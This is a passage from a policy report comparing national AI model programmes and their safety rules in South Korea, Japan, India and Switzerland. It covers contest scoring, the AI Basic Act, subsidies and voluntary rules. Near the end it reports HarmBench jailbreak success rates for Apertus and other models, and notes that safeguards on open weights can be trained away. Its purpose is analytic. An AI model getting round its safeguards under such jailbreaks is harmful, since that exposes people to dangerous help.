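- A panel of 185 members of the public awarded up to 10.

The ministry at first published only the best and average marks. After Motif objected, it released every team's scores.

| Part of the score | Maximum | Best mark | Average | Motif |
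|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| NIA test | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.8 | 27.1 |
| Start-up heads | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 (SK Telecom) | 68.8 | 65.8 |

Upstage finished with 69.9 points and LG with 69.0, according to ZDNet Korea's *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수* (2026).

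Motif's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the index, well ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31). The ministry itself said that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). But the index counted for only a quarter of the total. Han and Kim (2026) calculated in *Second Round of Dokpamo* that converting the scores to a 25-point scale reduced Motif's lead over LG from 16 points to about 4.

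Motif then scored between 4 and 5 points lower than each rival in the user tests. Without those tests, LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif, with 50.1 points against 51.8 for Upstage, 51.7 for Motif and 51.5 for SK Telecom.

The ministry also emphasised practical use in its comments on the winners. It praised Upstage for connecting its model to the Korean internet portal Daum and working with a Korean chip designer, SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments, and LG for reliability and risk management.

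### What safety was worth

The NIA test covered seven areas: mathematics, knowledge, understanding long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. The published breakdown does not give their weights. If all seven counted equally, safety was worth about 2.1 points out of 100, and safety and reliability together were worth about 4.3. In the first round, when the NIA test was smaller, an equal split would have given safety 2 points.

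At that weight, safety could hardly have affected the result. LG, the lowest of the three successful teams, finished 3.2 points ahead of Motif, so any one of the three could have scored zero for safety and still gone through. Full marks on the entire NIA test would have raised Motif's total to 68.1, which would still have been the lowest. In the last weeks before the deadline, a team would have gained more from nine extra points on the index than from the whole safety category.

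The four models' NIA scores were also close, ranging from 12.7 to 13.4. Either the models were about equally good at these tasks, or the test was too easy to tell them apart. A harder test would have given safety more influence without changing its weight.

The experts may have given safety some extra weight. LG received their highest mark, and Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that its work on safe and trustworthy AI counted in its favour. LG also had the lowest index score of the four, so a contestant with a reputation for caution could survive without leading on performance. But safety was not one of the experts' three published headings.

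The contest therefore resembles the small domestic race described earlier. The ministry scored safety, but probably weighted it too lightly to give the teams much reason to spend time on it. There is no public evidence that any team cut its safety work as a result.

### Motif's objection and the ministry's reply

Motif asked the ministry for detailed scores, the experts' reasons and a reassessment, but said it did not want to re-enter the contest. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif also asked whether users had known which company made each model. The users did know, so a famous name could have helped LG or SK Telecom, although nobody has shown how much.

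Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the ministry, replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria and the ministry had announced them on 17 June. He accepted that Motif had done well on a respected index, but said the project also aimed to spread AI through businesses and daily life. The ministry had raised the experts' marks for practical use from 10 to 15 after complaints about the first round. Kim also told ZDNet Korea that the separate NIA test existed partly to measure safety and reliability, which the index did not cover.

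The agency that runs the contest dismissed the objection on 10 September. ZDNet Korea reported that the notice gave no reasons, but that the ministry had promised to explain them separately.

Motif's rivals complained too. An American data company, AfterQuery, had said that it worked on Motif 3, and they suspected that Motif had trained the model to do well on the index. Motif said the work was meant to improve the model's performance as an agent. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation. But people in the industry said in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토* (서, 2026) that a tester who sees only a model's answers cannot establish how the company trained it. A safety test would have the same weakness if developers knew roughly what was in it, and they would have more reason to prepare for it if it carried more points.

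For the third round, the ministry and the teams are discussing whether to hide the names of companies and models from users. 김 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, reports that the teams have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models and that the ministry plans to finish the evaluation in mid-February. The ministry originally planned to choose the two finalists by the end of 2026.

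### A second programme for a frontier model

The contest has not brought Korea close to its original target of 95 percent of the leading models' performance. In mid-August the leading American models scored between 61 and 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, so a Korean model needed more than 57 to meet the target. Motif 3 reached about three-quarters of the top score, and LG's model about half.

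In August the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether a competition designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI was changing every three to six months. By late September there were reports that the ministry might drop the final round. Bae denied this and said Korea should continue the contest and pursue a frontier model at the same time. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, did not accept the explanation that American and Chinese AI had advanced. He wrote in a post that they were already advancing when the contest began, and that "What was lacking was our strategy" (quoted in Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

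The new frontier programme is much larger than the contest:

| | National model contest | Frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | About 200 billion won at the start; another 120 billion won of processors for the third round | 4.7 trillion won planned ($3.5 billion) |
| Processors | About 1,000 Nvidia B200s per team | 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors |
| Form of support | Grants and loaned computing power | Shares, with matching private investment |
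| Next step | Two finalists in February 2027 | Start in March 2027 |

The plan for a frontier AI project includes 3.9 trillion won for processors and 800 billion won for training data, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. On 2 December parliament passed a 2027 budget with 9.4 trillion won for AI. About 4.6 trillion won of this will start work on a top-level national model, including computing power, data and support for researchers, according to 김 (2026) in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

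The ministry's main reason for the change was Anthropic's Mythos model, which appeared in April 2026. Officials concluded that frontier AI had become a national security asset, especially because of cyberattacks. They did not cite another government's subsidies as a reason. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, reported that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister, said competing on equal terms with American companies was unrealistic and set the goal of coming close to China's best open models. The Korean programme's benchmark is therefore China's state-backed developers.

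The ministry first considered giving this work to the contest's two finalists. Bae told parliament that giving them more than 10,000 processors each would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry chose to hold an open call and buy shares instead of making grants. It has not decided whether to set up a special company for the project. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member, worried that a company with 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private money could become a privileged monopoly, and that the government might press businesses to contribute (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*).

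The contest's finalists can either keep about 1,000 processors each throughout 2027 and develop models for particular industries, or join the frontier programme. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that both programmes have a future. He says that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will probably use its model and ignore the others.

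Putting most of the money into one project could reduce the pressure from domestic eliminations. It would also move Korea closer to the front of the global race, where the theoretical models suggest that extra compute matters more.

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before the contest began, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users they are dealing with AI and label certain output. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring, lending and energy supply, must manage its risks, explain its results where possible and keep people in charge of it.

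Article 32 requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Unlike China's rules on public chatbots, these duties do not mainly concern the content a model may generate.

The Act's implementing decree applies Article 32 to systems whose training used at least 10^26 calculations. The ministry can also consider how advanced a system is and how much risk it poses. When the Act took effect, the ministry said no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria.

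The contest's models are probably well below the threshold. A B200 processor can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 calculations a second at a precision commonly used in training, and large training runs often achieve around 40 percent of the maximum. If a team used all 1,000 of its state-funded processors to train one model for six months, it would perform:

1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 calculations

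That is about one-seventh of the Korean threshold. A team could add its own processors, as SK Telecom has done, but it would need a great many to reach the threshold. The same training run would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A Korean company could therefore have to assess a national model for catastrophic risks before selling it in Europe, without having an equivalent duty at home.

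The frontier programme could change this quickly. Even if its 10,000 processors were no faster than B200s, they would perform 10^26 calculations in a little over four months, so the programme's first large model could be the first Korean model that Article 32 covers.

The penalties are weak, however. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $22,000. If a developer breaches Article 32, the ministry must first order it to stop or correct the breach, and can fine it only for disobeying. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect, and to limit investigations during that time to exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of human rights. It says companies need time to prepare. The European Union has also postponed parts of its AI Act.

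The ministry has more power over the contestants through funding than through fines. Officials value six months' use of each team's processors for the third round at about 40 billion won. The maximum fine equals the value of just over three hours of this support.

The Act does not apply to AI used solely for national defence or security. SK Telecom has supplied its earlier A.X K1 model for defence use, so some applications of the national models may be exempt.

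### What the AI Safety Institute tests

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body under the science ministry. The AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis, but it cannot stop a model's release. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, described it as a partner for companies and not a regulator. It takes part in joint tests with institutes abroad.

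In the first round of the contest, it helped the NIA assess safety and reliability. The ministry published only a single mark for the whole NIA test, so outsiders cannot tell how each model did on safety or whether any of them gave dangerous answers. The state already requires contestants to submit models, technical reports and training logs. Releasing the safety results separately would take little effort and would let buyers compare the models.

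The institute did more specific work on a model from Kakao, a Korean internet company that was not one of the five contestants. The ministry published the safety evaluation in December 2025. The tests covered harmful output such as violent and discriminatory language, as well as more dangerous subjects including weapons and security. The ministry reported that Kakao's model was safer than comparable models from Meta and the French company Mistral. But those models were small and older, so the result provides little evidence about the risks of a frontier system.

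### One ministry with two jobs

The science ministry funds the national models, decides which companies stay in the contest, receives the safety reports that Article 32 requires and enforces the Act. Under the frontier programme, the state would also own shares in a developer. If that developer's model showed a dangerous ability just before release, the ministry would have to decide whether to order a correction that could delay its own flagship project.

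The government responds that promotion and safety support each other, because people and businesses are more likely to use AI they trust. It presents the Act as mainly a law for developing the industry, with as little regulation as possible, and has set up a help desk for companies unsure of their duties. Officials also point out that outside experts judged the contest, the teams agreed to the criteria, and a separate committee considered Motif's objection.

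Those safeguards mostly protect companies from unfair treatment. They do little to protect the public if the ministry and all its chosen companies want the same thing, such as a quick release. Letting contestants help set the criteria may make this worse, since none of them has an obvious interest in a safety test it might fail. According to ZDNet Korea, the government said in November 2026 that it would adjust the Act to support innovation by companies, which suggests that the ministry still gives priority to promotion.

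An independent regulator might be firmer. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined SK Telecom about 135 billion won over a data breach in August 2025, the same month the science ministry chose the company for its contest. That is roughly 4,500 times the largest fine the AI Basic Act allows. The commission was enforcing privacy law, which allows much larger penalties, but it also had no national model to protect.

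Even without a new regulator, the ministry could make safety a condition of its funding. It planned to open the call for the frontier programme once parliament had passed the budget. It could refuse further investment in any developer whose model failed a safety test, just as it removed Naver Cloud for failing the independence test. 김 reports that companies also want the state to become an early customer for Korean AI, and public buyers could require published safety tests in their contracts.

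## Japan and India: large public programmes with mostly voluntary rules

Japan and India also pay for national AI models, but unlike South Korea, neither has a general AI law that can fine a developer for neglecting safety. Their governments may be lenient because they have begun to fund the industry, or they may have kept an older habit of guiding companies instead of regulating them. Whether the funding or the rules came first helps to distinguish between these explanations.

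### Japan's money for a national model

Japan's economy ministry, METI, began to support generative AI on a large scale in late 2023. 杉之尾, a METI official, lists 156.6 billion yen for computing capacity in Japan and 29 billion yen for developers. Since February 2024, the GENIAC programme has helped start-ups and other developers get computing power. It took on another 16 projects in June 2026, according to METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026).

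METI then put far more money into a single project. In December 2025 the news agency Jiji reported in *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* that the government planned to provide about 1 trillion yen over five years. A new company backed by SoftBank and others was expected to apply. That company, Noetra, won the contract in June 2026 together with the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research body.

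The project will receive 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) in its first year, about twice the whole 2023 package and roughly an eighth of METI's budget, which NeuronFeed reports as 3.07 trillion yen. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that later payments depend on progress.

Noetra has 44 investors, led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) sets out the plan. Noetra will start with a model for language and reasoning, add images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and aim by fiscal 2030 for a model that understands physical space well enough to guide robots. It also plans a computing centre with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors, due to open in June 2028.

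Japan has no equivalent to South Korea's threshold of 10^26 calculations for safety duties. Those processors could reach that threshold in about seven weeks, even if they were no faster than the B200s in the Korean contest.

The official reasons for the project are mostly about dependence on foreign AI. *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the basic plan from NEDO, the state agency that runs the project, argues that Japan needs a domestic model to protect data from its factories. It warns that foreign developers could otherwise determine how much electricity Japanese AI uses, and says the investment is too large for private companies alone. In a speech quoted by Asia Times, Noetra's president said a factory could shut down if foreign laws suddenly restricted the AI running its production line.

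METI also wants to help Japan catch up with the United States and China, as Jiji reported in *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*.

### What the Japanese grant requires

METI and NEDO attach many conditions to this money. Their call for proposals, NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), asked applicants to set numerical performance targets, avoid infringing intellectual property and stop technology from leaking. Applicants needed staff with experience of training foundation models from scratch. They also had to plan how to measure the project's effect on carbon emissions, and large emitters had to report their own emissions. Employers with official certificates for supporting women, parents or young workers got extra marks.

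None of the selection criteria concerns AI safety. One criterion covers "main risks", but its examples are problems with technology, data and computing resources that could delay the project. Outside experts will review the work every year and can end it, but under the basic plan they are to judge the model's performance and developments elsewhere in the field. The omission looks like a choice of priorities, because a contract that requires a developer to account for its emissions could just as easily require it to test whether its model would help with cyberattacks.

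NEDO will have unusual control over the main model because it will own it, whereas Japanese research contracts often let the contractor keep the intellectual property. It wants many Japanese companies to use the model as shared infrastructure, and feared that one company would otherwise monopolise it. As the owner, NEDO could withhold the weights until the model had passed safety tests. Its control would shrink quickly after that, because it plans to distribute the weights widely in Japan. The economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, expects some recipients to use the model in business overseas, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026).

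Japan pays for some safety work separately. NEDO (2026) advertises a contest with 800 million yen in prizes, and one of its themes is finding and reducing the risks of generative AI. The top three prizes for that theme total 150 million yen, or about 0.04 percent of the Noetra project's first-year budget. NEDO, AIST and three partners have also released guidelines and test methods, including some for AI in health care, according to Washinmura's *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026). These could help Noetra, but the basic plan does not require the company to use them.

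### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no fines for those that refuse. It does not require developers to test a model or report an accident.

The Act places most duties on the government, which must write guidelines that follow international norms, investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and advise companies based on what it finds. The Act also created an AI headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025. Existing laws on crime, privacy and copyright still apply to AI.

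The Act therefore strengthened Japanese rules slightly, because the government previously had only guidelines and no specific legal basis for asking an AI company what had gone wrong. A foreign developer could still ignore such a request without breaking any rule that carries a penalty.

### How India shares out cheap chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (103.7 billion rupees, or about $1.25 billion at the time). The government promised that the mission would "ensure the tech sovereignty of India", according to PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem*. The original budget divided the money as follows, with about 1 percent left for administration.

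| Part of the mission | Crore rupees | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44% |
| Innovation centre, which funds foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 19% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 9% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 7% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 2% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

India's government pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill for renting AI processors, most of which it does not own. Private cloud companies bid to supply them and must match the lowest price offered for each type. Start-ups, universities, students and public bodies can apply through an official website. Users pay an average of about 65 rupees (around 70 US cents) an hour for each processor, so a start-up that rented 100 of them for a month would pay roughly $50,000.

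The mission aimed for 10,000 processors and had 38,000 by December 2025, according to PIB, the government's press office. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported that the mission had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million processor-hours by August 2026. All 38,000 processors running together could supply that in about ten days. The total presumably excludes the largest awards to model developers, but the number of processors is clearly a poor guide to how much help developers have received.

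Spending also started slowly. The government budgeted Rs 552 crore for the IndiaAI Mission in 2024–25 and later cut this to Rs 173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. The government then set aside Rs 2,000 crore for the following year.

Joshi points out that American companies supplied all 38,000 processors. G42 has agreed to build a supercomputer in India with Cerebras, using Emirati money. Indian law will govern the machine and the data on it, so India would have the legal power to set safety conditions for the machine's users even though it did not pay for the hardware.

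### Sarvam and BharatGen

By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for foundation models, including 8 for small language models. The best-known developers are Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

Sarvam's award gave it six months' access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 processors. In February 2026 it presented two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Joshi reports that public services already use Sarvam's technology in education and health care, where rural patients can get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp. BharatGen received 988.6 crore rupees from the mission. Its Param2 model has 17 billion parameters and covers India's 22 officially recognised languages.

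Both developers are well behind the frontier, so their models probably add little to the risk of large-scale cyberattacks or biological weapons. Wrong medical advice in Marathi or Odia is a more immediate risk, and foreign developers have less reason to test for it. Public funding for tests in Indian languages could therefore improve safety. No public evidence indicates that either award depended on passing such tests.

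### What India's safety money has produced

The mission originally budgeted 20.46 crore rupees (about $2.5 million) in total for safe and trusted AI. It gave BharatGen alone about 48 times that amount.

The government has used it to support 13 projects in two rounds, mostly at universities. The first eight included tools for auditing algorithms, reducing bias, protecting privacy and making a model forget particular data. The second round added five, including several to detect deepfakes and one, Anvil, to probe language models for security weaknesses. These are useful tools that a small start-up might not have paid for, but they deal mainly with harms from ordinary use. The government has not made Sarvam or BharatGen publish results from them.

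In January 2025 India's government also announced an AI Safety Institute, which works through a network of universities and other partners. Like Japan's institute, it takes part in joint tests with institutes abroad but cannot stop the release of an AI model.

Low spending on safety would matter less if the rest of the mission rewarded safety, but the targets for 2025–26 mostly counted new facilities and companies. CeRAI's *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget* lists 20 units to prepare government datasets, 80 laboratories and finance for 25 start-ups.

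In February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, outlined a successor to the IndiaAI Mission, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *IndiaAI Mission 2.0*. The new programme would shift attention from infrastructure to research and wider use of AI, especially by small businesses. It would also cover chip design and fair payment for people whose work trains AI. The outline was a ministerial roadmap, not an approved budget, so it leaves open how much money would go to safety.

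### India's guidelines and its binding exceptions

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads CeRAI, a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the drafting committee. The guidelines set out seven principles, one of which is "Innovation over Restraint". They recommend voluntary commitments, a national database of AI incidents and a new group to coordinate ministries. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on technology, data protection and crime already cover many of the risks.

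Other Indian rules are binding and have become stricter. In February 2026 the government amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. The amendment also gave platforms 3 hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. After companies objected, the government dropped a draft requirement that labels cover at least a tenth of an image. India regulates what AI produces, as China does, but it has not required developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

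### Why the rules are voluntary

The preference for voluntary rules is older than the subsidies in both countries. Japan's communications ministry published guidelines for AI developers in 2017, and other official principles followed in 2019 and 2022 (飯野, 2024, *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*). By 2021, METI had concluded that general binding rules for AI were unnecessary at that stage. In India the IT ministry told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering an AI law, 11 months before the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission.

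| Date | Japanese money | Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | | Several sets of voluntary guidelines |
| May 2023 | A government council calls for domestic AI development | The same council calls for "guardrails" |
| February 2024 | GENIAC begins | AI Safety Institute opens; ruling-party lawmakers draft a binding law |
| April 2024 | | New voluntary guidelines for businesses |
| May 2025 | | AI Promotion Act passes without fines |
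| December 2025 | Press reports reveal the 1-trillion-yen plan | Cabinet approves the national AI plan |
| June 2026 | Noetra wins its contract | |

Japan's largest subsidy became public seven months after the Act passed. Officials may already have been considering it, but the Cabinet Office drafted the Act, while METI pays for the model. In South Korea, by contrast, one ministry does both jobs.

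The funding and the business guidelines also share a source, the May 2023 paper in which the AI Strategy Council urged Japan to build up its own generative AI as quickly as possible. METI's *「競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について* quotes the paper to justify the GENIAC subsidies, and 飯野 cites it as a reason for the guidelines. Ministers wanted a domestic AI industry before they subsidised one, and that aim led to both the subsidies and the light rules.

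In February 2024 a group of lawmakers from Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a law that would have imposed duties on developers of the most powerful models, including safety tests and reports to the government, with penalties for breaches. A year later a government panel instead recommended relying on existing laws and companies' own efforts wherever possible. The panel worried that Japan lagged behind other countries in developing and using AI, and that heavy regulation would discourage innovation.

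This looks like regulatory chill, because fear of falling behind helped keep a stricter rule from passing. But the panel worried mostly about competition from private American companies and foreign economies in general, so the case is weak evidence that one state's AI subsidies lower another's standards.

India is a clearer case of retreat. On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry told online platforms to get explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to the Indian public. Start-up founders and investors in India and abroad protested. Within days, the minister responsible said the requirement applied to large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry withdrew it for everyone but still asked platforms to label unreliable models. The cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March.

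The protests alone would probably have been enough to make the government drop its demand for permission, though the timing suggests it may also have wanted to avoid frightening the AI industry it was launching. Safety testing lost little as a result, because the demand was vague, came without consultation, and followed a row over Google Gemini's output about the prime minister.

### What the Delhi summit agreed

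India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that Britain began in 2023 with a meeting on the dangers of frontier AI. The Delhi meeting focused much more on development and investment. Sarvam and BharatGen showed their new models there, and according to CNAS, announcements after the summit helped bring India's total to 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country in its index.

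The summit's declaration recognised the importance of secure and trustworthy AI and supported voluntary measures led by industry. It also described a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries may choose to use. The declaration did not limit dangerous capabilities or require testing before release.

Eighty-eight countries and international organisations initially endorsed the declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The American and British governments had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris in 2025. None of the leading AI powers publicly refused this time, probably more because the text required little of them than because they had reached a new consensus. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

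Leading developers, including Sarvam, made separate voluntary commitments to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve tests in different languages and settings. The language tests could be valuable in India, for the reasons given above. At the Seoul summit in 2024, by contrast, companies had promised to define which risks were so severe that they would not develop or release a model unless they could reduce those risks. The Delhi commitments left that promise in place but did not add to it.

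### The argument over voluntary rules

Critics say voluntary rules fail when a company has the most to gain by ignoring them, as it does in a race. A voluntary incident database has a similar problem, because the companies with the worst incidents have the strongest reason not to report them.

Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue in *Sovereign AI* that India is paying for computing power and models without a coordinated way to govern the models afterwards. Both work at the consulting firm Accenture, though the paper gives their personal views. Updates and training on users' feedback can change how a model behaves, so a single check before release is not enough. They want lasting institutions that can audit models, correct bias and control updates. They are partly concerned about sovereignty, since an Indian model could gradually come to depend on foreign services, but the same institutions would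 also help with safety.

Both governments reply that AI changes faster than parliaments can legislate, that guidelines are easier to revise than laws, and that existing laws punish many of the harms people fear. Indian officials add that they will legislate if those laws prove inadequate. This reply is reasonable for fraud or discrimination, where courts can act after the harm and deter others, but much less convincing for a catastrophe, because no later penalty could make up for it.

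Existing laws can give governments some leverage over technology companies, as India's response to a case in January 2026 shows. Users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, were producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the social network that hosts Grok, to make improvements. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done and warned that it could lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. X then told Indian officials that it had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. Many other governments were pressing X at the same time, so it is hard to say how much India's threat achieved.

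That threat worked through a law on platforms, which would not cover a laboratory that was training a dangerous model but had not yet released it. Both governments could use funding to fill this gap for the models they pay for, without passing a law. India could make access to its cheapest processors conditional on safety tests. Japan has an opportunity every year, because METI and NEDO have promised to revise the benchmarks for the Noetra project as the technology changes, and the first review is due by the end of March 2027.

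## Switzerland and Singapore: public models and testing tools built to shared rules

Japan and India have large home markets for national AI models. Switzerland has about nine million people and Singapore about six million, so anything they build needs users abroad, who have no particular reason to trust it. Swiss universities trained a model to comply with the European Union's rules, although Switzerland is not a member. Singapore has no general AI law, but its government funds tools that companies anywhere can use to test AI. Both countries hope to benefit from the influence large markets have on rules elsewhere, Switzerland by meeting a shared standard and Singapore by helping to develop one.

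### Training Apertus from scratch

Switzerland's two federal technology universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes training it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages. About 40 percent of the text was not in English.

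The team published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that rebuild its dataset. Most open-weight developers release only the finished weights, so outsiders can run their models but cannot examine the code and data used to train them.

Most of the public funding came as computing time. According to Swisscom (2025), the Swiss telecoms company, which also contributed, CSCS provided more than 10 million processor-hours on its Alps supercomputer for Apertus and related models. The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, provided funding too.

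The larger model's main training run took about 6 million processor-hours, not counting failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a team with a working system could repeat it in 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia processors, or 8.8 million processor-hours. They give no cost in francs, but at an illustrative $2 per processor-hour, the repeat run would cost about $18 million before salaries and experiments. That is less than 1 percent of what Japan is giving Noetra in its first year.

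The run required 6.74 × 10^24 calculations. Noetra's planned computing centre could do that in just over three days, on the same cautious assumptions about its processors as before.

### Designing for European data rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data and to have a policy for respecting copyright, including owners' opt-outs from AI training. The Act exempts open-source developers from some other paperwork but not from these two duties.

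Website owners often opt out through a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated programs may collect. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect the text, so later objections don't affect text they already have. The Apertus team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of up to two million major websites and removed text from sites that objected, including text collected as early as 2013. This reduced their English data by about 8 percent and their data in other languages by about 4 percent.

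The model's developers also replaced email addresses, bank account numbers and similar details with markers, and removed the most toxic 5 percent of documents in nine languages. To stop the model from reciting its training data, they left about 2 percent of tokens out of the calculation used to train it to predict the next token, so it never learned some of the links between tokens needed to repeat a passage word for word.

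They tested this by inserting passages from books into the data up to 128 times. When given the start of a passage, Apertus produced text that was no closer to the real continuation than text from unrelated books. The method sometimes failed when slightly different copies of a passage were already on the web, because a word left out of one copy could appear in another.

These precautions made the model less capable. In *Apertus*, a peer-reviewed version of the work, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model on a public dataset, with and without examples whose licences were too restrictive. Removing those examples lowered the average score on 13 tests from 0.466 to 0.435, or about 7 percent. Most of the loss was in general knowledge. The effect on safety was mixed, as scores for truthfulness improved but those for avoiding social bias and recognising toxic language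 fell slightly.

The Swiss team could accept that loss more easily than a private developer competing for customers or a team in South Korea's contest, because its funding did not depend on beating anyone. This is good evidence that public money can pay for openness and compliance that competition would discourage.

The team has also used compliance as a selling point. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative's home page, *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, described Apertus as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November the corresponding passage on the initiative's new page, *Open weights, open data, open science*, was headed "Responsible at Scale" and no longer mentioned the Act. The page still listed the same precautions, so the reason for the change is unclear.

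### Safety tests and removable safeguards

The European duties that Apertus was designed to meet mostly concern data and transparency. Training Apertus took about two-thirds of the 10^25 calculations at which the EU AI Act's duties on large-scale risk normally begin. The model could therefore comply fully without anyone testing whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

The team did run safety tests, including HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. Researchers put the requests to a model both directly and in "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round its safeguards. The table compares Apertus with two other publicly backed models and two from large companies.

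| Model | Knowledge score | Coding score | Harmful direct requests fulfilled | Harmful jailbreak requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 61.8 | 60.0 | 10.3% | 36.2% |
| EuroLLM 22B (European Union) | 57.1 | 59.1 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| ALLaM 7B (Saudi Arabia) | 51.2 | 47.8 | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 71.6 | 85.7 | 24.7% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 73.1 | 85.0 | 13.1% | 10.1% |

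Apertus refused most harmful requests when asked directly but was much easier to jailbreak than EuroLLM or ALLaM. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they did not try to make it resist jailbreaks because anyone who downloads the weights can remove such safeguards with further training. They left this protection to the organisations that offer Apertus to users.

A skilled attacker could undo safeguards built into the model. But many people who might misuse a chatbot have neither the skill nor the hardware to retrain it, so the safeguards would still stop some of them. Leaving protection to deployers also makes it vary from one service to the next.

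Because safeguards can be removed, the team relied on keeping unwanted material out of the training data. But its filters checked for opt-outs, personal details and toxic language, so a technical text about making explosives could pass all three if it was written in inoffensive language.

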